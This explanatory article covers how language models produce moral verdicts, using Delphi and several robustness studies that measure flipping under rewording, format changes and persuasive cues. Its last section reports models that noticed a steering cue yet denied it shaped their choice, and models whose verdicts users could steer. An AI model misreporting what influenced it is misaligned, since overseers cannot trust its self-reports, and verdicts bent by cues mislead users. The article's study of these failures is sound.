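# When AI Moral Judgments Should Inform Real Decisions, and Why to Test Them Before Using Them

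## What a language model's moral judgment is, and how it reaches a decision

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People readily ask them moral questions, such as whether a friend was wrong to break a promise or which of two patients should get the last hospital bed, and the chatbots usually answer. A *verdict* is a model's stated moral judgment on a case, such as who is at fault or what someone ought to do.

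Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They say the models increasingly serve as moral advisors and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions, and they worry that existing tests mostly check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Whether such a match is a reason to act on a model's verdict depends on how the model reaches the verdict and what people take the verdict to mean.

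### From text prediction to a verdict

Developers first train the model to predict text. They give it an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Much of this text is about right and wrong, including advice columns, court reports and arguments on forums, so the model learns patterns in how people praise and blame. At this stage, training rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the opinions in it are sound.

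A researcher can get a verdict from a language model by giving it a description of an act, followed by a slot for a label, and comparing the probabilities of the possible labels. If "wrong" gets 0.7, "okay" 0.2 and "good" 0.1, the verdict is "wrong". Someone who sees only that label won't know that the other labels had a combined probability of 0.3.

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) described the usual method for the further training that chatbots go through. A second model learns from crowdsourced feedback to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then adjust the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. Critics whom Rystrøm cites call the result a "tyranny of the crowd workers", because the raters' tastes end up in the product. Some developers also use a list of principles, which somebody has to write. A model compares draft answers with the list, and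 its assessments guide the training.

A model's verdict also depends on the prompt, the text it receives when someone asks for a judgment. The prompt supplies the facts, or one party's version of them, and often the permitted answers. Chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before answering. That reasoning is generated text as well, and it affects the verdict because the model predicts its answer from all the text before it.

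### Delphi

Most commercial chatbots mix all these influences in proportions that outsiders can't see. Delphi is easier to study. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, built it with university colleagues solely to produce moral judgments, and released it in October 2021. It was the first system of its kind to attract wide public attention.

The fullest account comes from Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that had already been trained further to answer common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgments on everyday situations. About 1.5 million came from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, and the rest came from three smaller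 ones. The people who made the judgments were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

A user types in a situation or a question, and Delphi returns a class (positive, negative, or a matter of individual discretion) with a short phrase. For "killing a bear", the phrase is "it's wrong". For "killing a bear to save a child", it is "it's okay", but for "killing a bear to please a child", it is "it's wrong" again. On 259 situations that the team wrote to test this sensitivity to context, Delphi beat GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020, by 16.1% in accuracy.

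The idea behind Delphi's design goes back to 1951, when the philosopher John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" that would collect many people's judgments on many cases and look for patterns in them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must correct those patterns, because many people can share the same prejudice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi implements only the first part, finding patterns in people's judgments, though they also tried versions with some correction of the kind Rawls described.

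On 1,000 Norm Bank items that Delphi had not seen in training, a majority of three crowdworkers judged Delphi's answers plausible 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had no worked examples in its prompt for that score, and with 30 examples it reached 82.8%. More than half of the gap therefore closed without any retraining, which suggests that GPT-3 had partly been failing to give the kind of answer the test required. The later GPT-4 scored 79.5% with no examples. Delphi also had an advantage because the test items came from the same collection as its training data. GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, which gave the laboratory figure at launch as 92.1%, reported that accuracy "in the wild" fell to a little over 80%.

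### Three things a verdict can be taken for

Delphi's response to a query about eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka was "it is normal". Jiang and colleagues count this as an error because people there regard the practice as unclean and offensive.

If the verdict is a prediction of what people would say, its accuracy depends on which people it is about. It is wrong about diners in Colombo but may well be right about American crowdworkers. Anyone can check such a prediction by asking the people concerned. Rystrøm did something similar for American opinion, using Delphi's responses to political statements and data from ISideWith, a website that matches voters to parties through a questionnaire.

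Rystrøm first asked whether Delphi was less certain where the public was more divided. The measure of division was 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of respondents who answered yes. It is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of Delphi's probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral", scaled to be 0 when one answer gets all the probability and 1 when the three share it equally. The two measures were not associated. Delphi was confident about most questions, including those that divided the public.

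The second test treated Delphi's output as a forecast of the percentage answering yes, and measured how far off it was for supporters of different parties. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the fit was 0.11 better for Democrats than for respondents as a whole, and 0.14 worse for Republicans. Rystrøm concedes that ISideWith's users choose to take part and probably don't represent the country, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, a system can agree with crowdworkers nine times in ten and be a poor guide on questions that divide the wider public.

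A verdict can also be evidence of the model's own tendencies, whether or not it is correct. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the team changed the wording to "poor people *should* have the right to own property", disagreement fell to 0.2%. One plausible explanation is that the first wording can be read as a description of how the world treats poor people, in which case some of the answers counted as biased were cynical descriptions of that treatment. The team interprets the result similarly, but adds that for some groups, including homeless people, the disagreement persisted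 under either wording.

Finally, the verdict may be a claim about what is right. Such a claim has to be supported by reasons. A survey can't settle it, since most people in a place can be mistaken, and neither can a record of the model's habits. Jiang and colleagues avoid making this kind of claim by presenting the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' judgments, which they don't necessarily endorse. But "it's wrong" is phrased as a moral claim, and Delphi's answers don't include the qualification "according to most of the American crowdworkers surveyed". Someone who asks a chatbot "was I wrong to leave?" probably doesn't want a forecast of survey results.

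### The public demonstration

Ai2 put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, the day the paper appeared, as a website called Ask Delphi. Three days later, the site described it as "a computational model for descriptive ethics", meaning people's moral judgments on everyday situations (Downes, 2021, *Ask Delphi*). So from the start, its makers presented its answers as predictions of people's opinions. But according to a news article preserved by the AI Incident Database, visitors typed in almost any situation and simply received "it's bad" or "it's acceptable". The answers spread quickly on social media.

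Many of the answers spread because they were absurd or offensive. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan collected some in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. In these answers, spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was "okay" but spending $15 billion was wasteful, and mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children was immoral. Visitors could also fairly easily get racist and sexist answers, and some in favour of genocide.

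According to Allen and Karlan, Delphi's makers put up a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards added terms with three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. The terms described Delphi as "designed to investigate the promises and more importantly, the limitations" of modelling moral judgments. The verdict on potatoes disappeared as the software went from version 1.0 to 1.0.4. Liwei Jiang, the lead author, told Futurism that "Delphi is not built to give people advice" and called it a research prototype.

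The makers' papers are consistent with this. The launch paper, *Delphi* (2021), opened by asking what it would take to teach a machine to behave ethically, and conceded that applying broad moral rules to real situations is "far more complex" than stating them. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions, and left theorists and society at large to debate whether a better successor might one day give such advice. They still described Delphi in much the same way, as a model of what people judge, but they had added explicit warnings and changed the conditions of access. The project's code page now tells researchers to fill in a form for the dataset and to write to Jiang and colleagues for the model.

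The demonstration did produce useful data for research. The team selected 78,131 of the public's queries, many of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had at least three annotators check each of Delphi's answers and correct the bad ones. A version also trained on these corrections disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, down from 1.3%. Critics of the project thought the problem went beyond faulty answers, and questioned whether anyone should automate ethical judgment at all.

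### One question, first tested and then acted on

Ask Delphi's makers treated it as an experiment, while at least some visitors presumably used it for advice. The same text can serve either purpose, and an ordinary quarrel illustrates the difference.

Ana and Ben have agreed to share a flat until the end of June. In May, Ben's father falls ill and Ben moves home. Who should pay Ben's share of the June rent?

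A researcher puts this case to a model two hundred times, sometimes swapping the names and sometimes having Ben tell the story. Ana and Ben are invented, and the researcher is doing *diagnostic evaluation*, which means eliciting verdicts only to learn how a model behaves and fails, with nobody's treatment depending on the answers. The researcher might find, for example, that the model blames whichever flatmate isn't telling the story.

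Now suppose Ana and Ben are real people. Ana describes the dispute to a chatbot, reads that Ben should pay half, thinks about it, and asks him for half. This is *deployed use*, because the verdict informs a real decision. It is the kind called *advisory use*, in which a person sees the output and then decides. If the flatmates instead paid through a rent-sharing app that sent the dispute to a model and charged Ben's card according to the reply, that would be *binding use*, in which the verdict takes effect without a person deciding the case.

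The model and its answer might be identical in all three situations, but the consequences of the answer differ, and a label on a website can't determine them. For example, a visitor who ticked Delphi's boxes and then asked about a real quarrel was making advisory use of a research prototype. The line between advisory and binding use can also blur. If the app employs someone to approve four hundred of these charges an hour, that person sees each verdict but has about nine seconds to consider it, which is hardly enough to make a decision.

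### Routes into decisions

A model's moral judgment most familiarly reaches a decision through personal advice. Jiang and colleagues observe that millions of people already rely on chatbots as decision aids, and a question about a job or a marriage often involves a moral question. This is the simplest form of advisory use. How closely people follow such advice has to be determined by experiment.

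When an institution uses a model, the person affected is not the one consulting it. Jiang and colleagues mention résumé screening as a task with moral implications that organisations already give to AI systems. Content moderation is another such task, and they tested Delphi on it. After extra training on samples of 100 labelled posts at a time, Delphi beat the best competing model at identifying hateful posts in two standard collections, by 4.05% on one and 5.81% on the other. This was a benchmark experiment, not a working moderation system. A platform that adopted such a classifier would still have to choose between sending flagged posts to a human moderator, which is advisory use, and removing them automatically, which is binding. A hospital would face a similar choice, with much more at stake, if it asked a model to rank patients for triage or draft a recommendation for its ethics committee.

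A model's moral verdicts can also be used to score another model's writing, without readers seeing them. Jiang and colleagues had a story-writing model propose several continuations and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive one. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than the strongest alternatives, with no loss in language quality. Training a chatbot to follow written principles can work in a similar way on a much larger scale, since a model's assessments of draft answers then shape the chatbot's replies to everyone who uses it.

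The last way a model's judgment can reach a decision is through an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt what they do next. A language-model agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools such as a web browser. The harness repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, without needing a human to step in. In an early and harmless example, reported by Jiang and colleagues, researchers used Delphi to steer agents in text-based computer games away from harmful actions. The same arrangement can be used in agents that handle email or payments. If the harness prompts a model to judge whether a proposed step is acceptable and goes ahead when the answer is yes,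 that is binding use, and it may happen many times during one task before anyone looks at the result.

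## Tests of whether a verdict survives a change of wording or format

A *perturbation test* changes how a case is presented while keeping its moral facts fixed, and counts how often a model's verdict changes. For example, the prompt for the rent dispute between Ana and Ben could call the permitted answers "A" and "B" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". If the verdict changes often, anyone who acts on it is acting partly on the wording.

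### How a perturbation test works

The researcher begins by collecting cases. Classic thought experiments are easy to control, but models' training data contains a great deal about them. Real disputes are closer to what people ask chatbots about. Recent disputes are safer than old ones, because the training data may include an old dispute along with the public's answers.

The researcher then measures the *noise floor*, which is how often a model gives a different verdict when the identical prompt is repeated. Some verdicts change by chance, and without this measurement the researcher would wrongly attribute those changes to the rewriting.

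It helps to repeat the prompts on different days. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. On 5 March 2026, 30% of the answers favoured pulling the lever. Nine days later, with the same prompt and the same version of the model, only 14% did. The rate was stable within each session, so a researcher who measured the variation between repeated runs in a single afternoon would have missed the drift. Himmelreich tentatively attributes it to a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which run outside the model.

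Next, the researcher rewrites the cases. If there are thousands of cases, a second model can rewrite them while people read a sample to check that the morally relevant facts are unchanged. Finally, the researcher compares the verdicts. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two versions.

Suppose a model judges 100 disputes. When it receives the same prompts again, 8 verdicts change, so the noise floor is 8%. When it receives versions with a different narrator, 20 change, so the flip rate is 20%. The new narrator probably accounts for about 12 of those 20 flips, but we can't tell which 12 from these counts.

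A second measure, *normalized entropy*, describes how widely a model's verdicts scatter when it judges one case many times. With *K* permitted verdicts, and *p*ₖ as the share of answers that gave verdict *k*, the formula is:

NE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose a model gives 15 verdicts on the rent dispute, each chosen from five permitted options, and 12 blame Ben while 3 blame nobody. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each share by its natural log, adding the results and reversing the sign gives 0.50. Dividing that by log 5, which is 1.61, gives 0.31. Fifteen identical verdicts would give 0, and three of each of the five verdicts would give 1.

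### Changing the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran the test on 2,939 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information.

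Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't one of the judges, then wrote eleven variants of each post. Three had surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence. Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". The remaining six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The four models produced 129,156 judgments on the variants and 35,268 on the originals.

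Two reviewers read 100 of the variants, and both thought all of them preserved the core conflict. One reviewer noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe their disagreements as minor, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence.

Across all the variants, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. The rate was 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasion cues and 24.3% for changes in point of view, compared with an average noise floor of 8.3%.

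Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise. This is roughly right, but their noise floor is too high. They count a case as noisy if any of three runs differed, whereas a flip compares one new verdict with the most common of three. Measured the same way as flips, the noise floor would be between one third and two thirds of theirs, or about 3% to 5.5%. Even by their measure, surface edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, against a noise floor of 3.9%. So irrelevant details probably change a few verdicts in every hundred.

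Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. The third-person versions flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person versions 21.3%. In 37.9% of the disputes, the verdict withstood the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Who tells a story can arguably matter morally, since a sensible listener makes allowances for a self-serving account, while a neutral summary presents the same claims as settled facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva partly accept this, conceding that a new point of view can subtly change how much control or intention a person seems to have had.

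The 24.3% also mixes the effect of the narrator with the effect of the labels, because the rewritten posts came with different questions and answer labels. The prompt for the original posts used the forum's own categories, such as "You're the Asshole", while the third-person prompt used labels such as "Main_At_Fault". Changes of format alone flipped nearly as many verdicts in the same study, so the labels may account for a good part of the 24.3%.

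The persuasion cues are weaker evidence of instability, because some of them add information. If a narrator admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", a change of verdict may be right. Telling the model that other people disapproved raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, as one might expect, but self-justification also raised it, by 1.9 points. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea, because caffeine often gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one. After Gemini replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed the narrator.

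Verdicts flipped more often in cases where the model already varied its verdict when given the same prompt repeatedly. The fitted curves predicted that 15% to 25% of verdicts would flip at a normalized entropy of about 0.05, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva used separate runs to measure entropy and flip rate, the correlation between the two was fairly modest, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Still, repeating a prompt a dozen times is an easy way to find out which verdicts need a second look.

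Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed most often, and those that blamed the other party changed least often. The exact rates are doubtful. For "No One At Fault", the paper gives 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in others. The higher figure belongs to a set of flip rates that can't all be right. In that set, the rate is 8.9% where the model first blamed the other party, as it did in 55.6% of verdicts, and at least 29.8% for each other kind of verdict. Those rates would give an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%. The ranking is plausible, but neither figure for "No One At Fault" is reliable enough to quote.

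Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 58% of the verdict flips were between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

### Changing the format

An *elicitation protocol* is how someone asks for a verdict, including the answer labels, whether the verdict or the explanation comes first, and where the instructions appear. When only the protocol changes, the narrator's tone and perspective stay the same, so nobody can justify a changed verdict by citing a change in the story.

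Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested three alternatives to their standard prompt on a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions into the system message, a separate block of text where developers usually put standing instructions. The third gave no instructions, so the model saw only the post.

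The table shows their flip rates for each model. The three protocol columns are less precise than the others because they are based on only 100 unaltered posts per model.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
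| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Of the four models, GPT-4.1 contradicted itself least when it received the same prompt again, and its verdicts held up best when the point of view changed. But it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions moved to another part of the prompt. A developer who tested the models only by repeating the same prompt would have picked GPT-4.1 as the most reliable.

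The biggest change came from removing the instructions. In the sample of 1,200, the models blamed only the narrator 38.2% of the time with the standard prompt and 9.2% without instructions. Without them, the models mostly replied with sympathy and practical advice. People who bring a quarrel to a chatbot probably write something closer to the prompt without instructions than to one with five labelled options, so a model that often condemns narrators in a test may rarely do so in conversation.

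Part of that fall comes from the scoring. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts and labeled too many of them as containing no verdict. On a set of replies that van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose partly for their ambiguity, it gave that label to 40%, compared with 15% to 19% for human readers. But it gave the label to only about 21% of the replies to unaltered posts. Even if all of those replies had actually blamed the narrator, the share blaming the narrator would be around 30%, still below 38.2%.

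Changing only the answer labels can have a large effect on a model's verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a well-known survey in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses which of two groups the car should kill. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered 53% of the valid answers from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, where choosing at random would alter 50%. The figure was 38% for Mistral 7B, 36% for Llama 3 8B and 20% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these changes are noise, because the models answered with some randomness, and the comparison doesn't show how often answers would change if the labels stayed the same.

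Oh and Demberg tried 16 formats, including different separators between the parts of the prompt and an instruction never to begin a reply with "I". Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 for 12.6% of the dilemmas, and Llama 2 7B did so for none. This standard is strict, because a dilemma fails if the answer changes in even one format. The larger model was fairly consistent on some questions, particularly whether to save humans or pets.

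A model's preference for an answer label can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that in an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, choosing "Case 1" meant sparing the old in about three quarters of the scenarios that compared old and young people, and sparing men in a similar share of those that compared the sexes. A model that favoured the words "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to value old people over young ones and men over women. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some of the models chose more or less at random on several of these questions.

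The models also faced an easier choice, between killing the pedestrians and sparing them. They did well on it across the different formats, so a failure to follow instructions doesn't fully explain their trouble with the dilemmas. Format affected some Reddit verdicts more than others. Those that blamed the other party changed in 40.5% of cases across the four protocols, while those that placed the blame elsewhere, or on no one, changed in about 80%.

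### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested a smaller change, the word "not". They wrote 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields such as medicine, law and finance, and gave them to 16 models. Each dilemma ended with a proposal, either that "They should" do something or that "They should not" do it. The models answered "agree" or "disagree" and then gave their reasons. Two longer versions of the proposal also mentioned the goal of the act. Each model answered all four versions of each dilemma 30 times, for a total of 26,880 answers.

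To compare the versions, Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act. Their *Negation Sensitivity Index* (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates:

NSI = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*)

Here *P*(*f*) is the endorsement rate under wording *f*. The index is 0 if the wording made no difference and 1 if the model always endorsed the act under one wording and never under another.

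In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Elkins and Chun report the answers of eight American commercial models together:

- "He should rob the store": 40% agreed, so endorsement was 40%.
- "He should not rob the store": 98% disagreed, so endorsement was 98%.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store: 44% agreed, so endorsement was 44%.
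- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store: none disagreed, so endorsement was 0%.

The index is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 for the first two versions and 0.98 − 0 = 0.98 for all four. The longer versions change more than the word "not", so 0.58 is the better measure of sensitivity to negation.

Across all 14 dilemmas and all four versions, the index ranged from 0.18 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two very small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, worse than one of the four small models. Elkins and Chun found that even the steadiest models varied more than chance would explain. They also suggest levels of human oversight based on the index.

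Rejecting both "should" and "should not" can be consistent, since someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can reasonably disagree with each. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, but when two trained annotators read 198 of the answers along with the reasons, only one answer took that position.

The annotators found a bigger problem with the forced choice. The agree-or-disagree scoring counted 102 of the 198 answers as endorsements, but the annotators classed 39 of these (38%) as something else. In 25 of the 39, the model's reasons opposed the act. For example, a model might disagree with "should not" and then explain why the act is wrong. The other 14 hedged, refused to judge, or treated the act as merely permissible. The forced choice had no option for any of these responses, and under a negative proposal every "disagree" counted as support for the act.

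The largest swing was in the four small models, whose scored endorsement rose from 24% under "should" to 77% under "should not". Human coding, which covered all the models, found a modest change in the opposite direction, with real support at 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". The sample was small, but it suggests that much of the swing came from how the models filled in the form.

The form of an answer matters most in some uses, such as when an agent's harness reads only the word "agree" or "disagree" and then acts, without anyone looking at the reasons. Elkins and Chun found that the decision and the reasons contradicted each other in 13% of the 198 answers, and in 32% of those from the small models. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to read the answers, but this didn't solve the problem because it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal.

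### Comparison with people

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's choices also depend on how the outcomes are described. A model whose verdicts change with the wording might therefore be no worse than the friend one would otherwise ask. To find out, researchers have to give the same rewordings to models and to people.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made that comparison in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The news site 404 Media illustrated their result with a pair of questions. In both, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One is whether you leave the call to help, and the other is whether you stay on the call rather than help. The models tended to answer "no" to both, which amounts to advising you to stay on the call in the first case and to leave it in the second.

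In the first of four studies, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 questions, including moral dilemmas such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and conflicts between self-interest and the common good such as whether to save water in a drought. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people were biased towards doing nothing in the moral dilemmas, and the models were more so. Only the models showed a preference for answering "no". A second study, with 474 new participants and more carefully matched wordings, gave the same result, as did a third that used everyday conflicts from the same Reddit forum as van Nuenen and Sachdeva.

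This is good evidence that models are less consistent than people when a question swaps "yes" and "no", but it doesn't show whether the same is true for other changes. Nobody in these studies asked people to judge the same Reddit post with a new narrator, and people might well change their verdicts if the narrator changed. It would be surprising if people changed their verdicts as often as the smaller models do when only labels such as "(A)" and "(B)" change.

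The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version given additional training as a chatbot had both. Neither bias appeared in the version trained only to predict text, or in one given additional training on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that trying to make the model behave well, by the standards of the company and its users, had "induced the biases documented in our paper". The comparison involved only one family of models, so other developers' training may have different effects.

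### Newer models

The most recent models tested are in Elkins and Chun's study, which includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the studies covers a model from the second half of 2026, so their percentages are poor estimates for current chatbots. It is harder to tell whether the problem itself is going away.

Larger models did better in Oh and Demberg's tests, but Elkins and Chun found only a weak and inconsistent link between size and stability. Several large flagship models in their study were moderately sensitive to negation.

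Another possible remedy is written reasoning before the answer, which many recent models produce. Its effect varies with the test. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 had a Negation Sensitivity Index of 0.20, against 0.47 for the non-reasoning version. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva turned on reasoning in Claude 3.7, the share of verdicts that stayed the same under their three structured protocols rose only from 67.8% to 69.2%. The share was 58.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 61.3% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. Perhaps reasoning reduces careless errors in reading a "not" but does less to stabilize verdicts on disputes that could reasonably go either way.

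Himmelreich's experiments show a similar split. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" in a prompt that named the trolley problem without describing it. It answered yes 99% of the time when asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The questions differ, since an act can be permissible without being something one should do. But when Himmelreich kept the words "Should I" and described the situation in full, GPT-4o answered yes 100% of the time. The 14% figure was mostly due to refusals and evasive replies, which made up 69% of the answers to the first prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini were much steadier, answering yes between 86% and 100% of the time under every wording.

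The reasoning models gave inconsistent answers on a harder dilemma, whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the tram. When the prompt described the dilemma, o3-mini answered yes 71% of the time. When the prompt named it, o3-mini usually refused to answer and answered yes 2% of the time.

Consistent answers also do not always reflect a firm moral view. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to nearly every version of the lever question, and it kept answering yes when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

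Anyone planning to use a newer model can repeat the test fairly cheaply, since Himmelreich's comparison of wordings needed only 100 requests for each model and prompt. A company that wants to settle rent disputes would learn more from a hundred runs of its own prompt on its own cases, repeated a week later, than from a published flip rate for GPT-4.1.

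## Tests of whether a verdict can be swayed by context or by the user

Someone who brings a quarrel to a chatbot rarely gives only the facts. Ana might add that she has had an awful week, that her friends agree with her, or that she hopes to hear that Ben should pay the rent. None of this has much to do with what Ben owes. Some tests add material like this to a case and measure which way the verdict moves. A flip rate counts every change alike, but direction also matters because if the verdict moves the way the added material favors, whoever writes the prompt can steer it.

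### Matched cues in both directions

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) presents each choice to a model under three conditions: no cue, a cue favouring option A, and the same cue flipped to favour option B. The paper calls this an *influence-pair audit*.

In the main task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. Each group had one to ten members, and the groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. Most of the seven cues were single sentences, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, a survey result, or a claim about what a thoughtful assistant would do. The longest contained three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved. The team also adapted BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas,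 a set of everyday conflicts between values. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning.

On average, a cue shifted the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points on the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the prompts without a cue, to measure noise, moved the rate by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

The most extreme case came from BBQ questions about which of two people, one old and one younger, has a favourable trait. Without a cue, DeepSeek chose the younger person 47% of the time, which looks almost even-handed. That rate fell to 2% when the prompt included a statement that a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favour old people, and rose to 95% when the statement favoured younger people instead.

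Blandfort and colleagues also measure these shifts in log-odds, because a move from 95% to 99% is harder to produce than one from 50% to 54%. Their measure of *steerability* towards an option is:

*s* = log(odds of choosing it with the cue) − log(odds of choosing it without the cue)

For the younger person, the odds rose from 0.47/0.53 to 0.95/0.05, so *s* is about 3.1. For the old person, they rose from 0.53/0.47 to 0.98/0.02, so *s* is about 3.8. By this measure, DeepSeek was somewhat easier to push towards the old person, although the shift towards the younger person was slightly larger in percentage points.

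This case probably exaggerates how easily a cue can overturn a considered verdict. BBQ normally lets a model answer "unknown", but Blandfort and colleagues removed that option to force a choice. When a question gives no basis for choosing, there is little to outweigh a hint about the desired answer.

An even split without cues is also a poor guide to how a model responds to pressure. On the rescue task and BBQ, in roughly 40% of the conditions where the model had shown no detectable preference, the model was significantly easier to push one way than the other. This asymmetry can be good. For example, models tended to link negative traits with poor people, but cues moved them away from that stereotype much more easily than towards it.

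### Cues that backfire

Some cues made models more likely to choose the option the cue argued against. When DeepSeek with reasoning had to choose between saving five young people and six old people, it normally saved the six old people. After a cue favouring the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. Across all the models, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects on the rescue task ran against the cue, as did 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of these, since about three quarters of its significant effects on the rescue task and BBQ ran against the cue.

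In such cases, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, which suggests that they were overcorrecting for a request that looked biased. Backfires were twice as common when a cue went against a model's existing preference as when it supported that preference (26.1% versus 13.1% on the rescue task). A developer who adds a sentence to correct a bias could therefore make the bias worse.

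The team then asked models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them, and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of the trials with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Some of those denials may be correct, because if a cue raises the share of contrary choices from 50% to 65%, about three quarters of those choices would have happened anyway. But the denials don't reveal a shift that is obvious in the totals, so running the prompt without the cue is safer than asking the model. DeepSeek, which rarely backfired, was an exception, admitting the cue's effect in 92% of its backfire trials on the rescue task.

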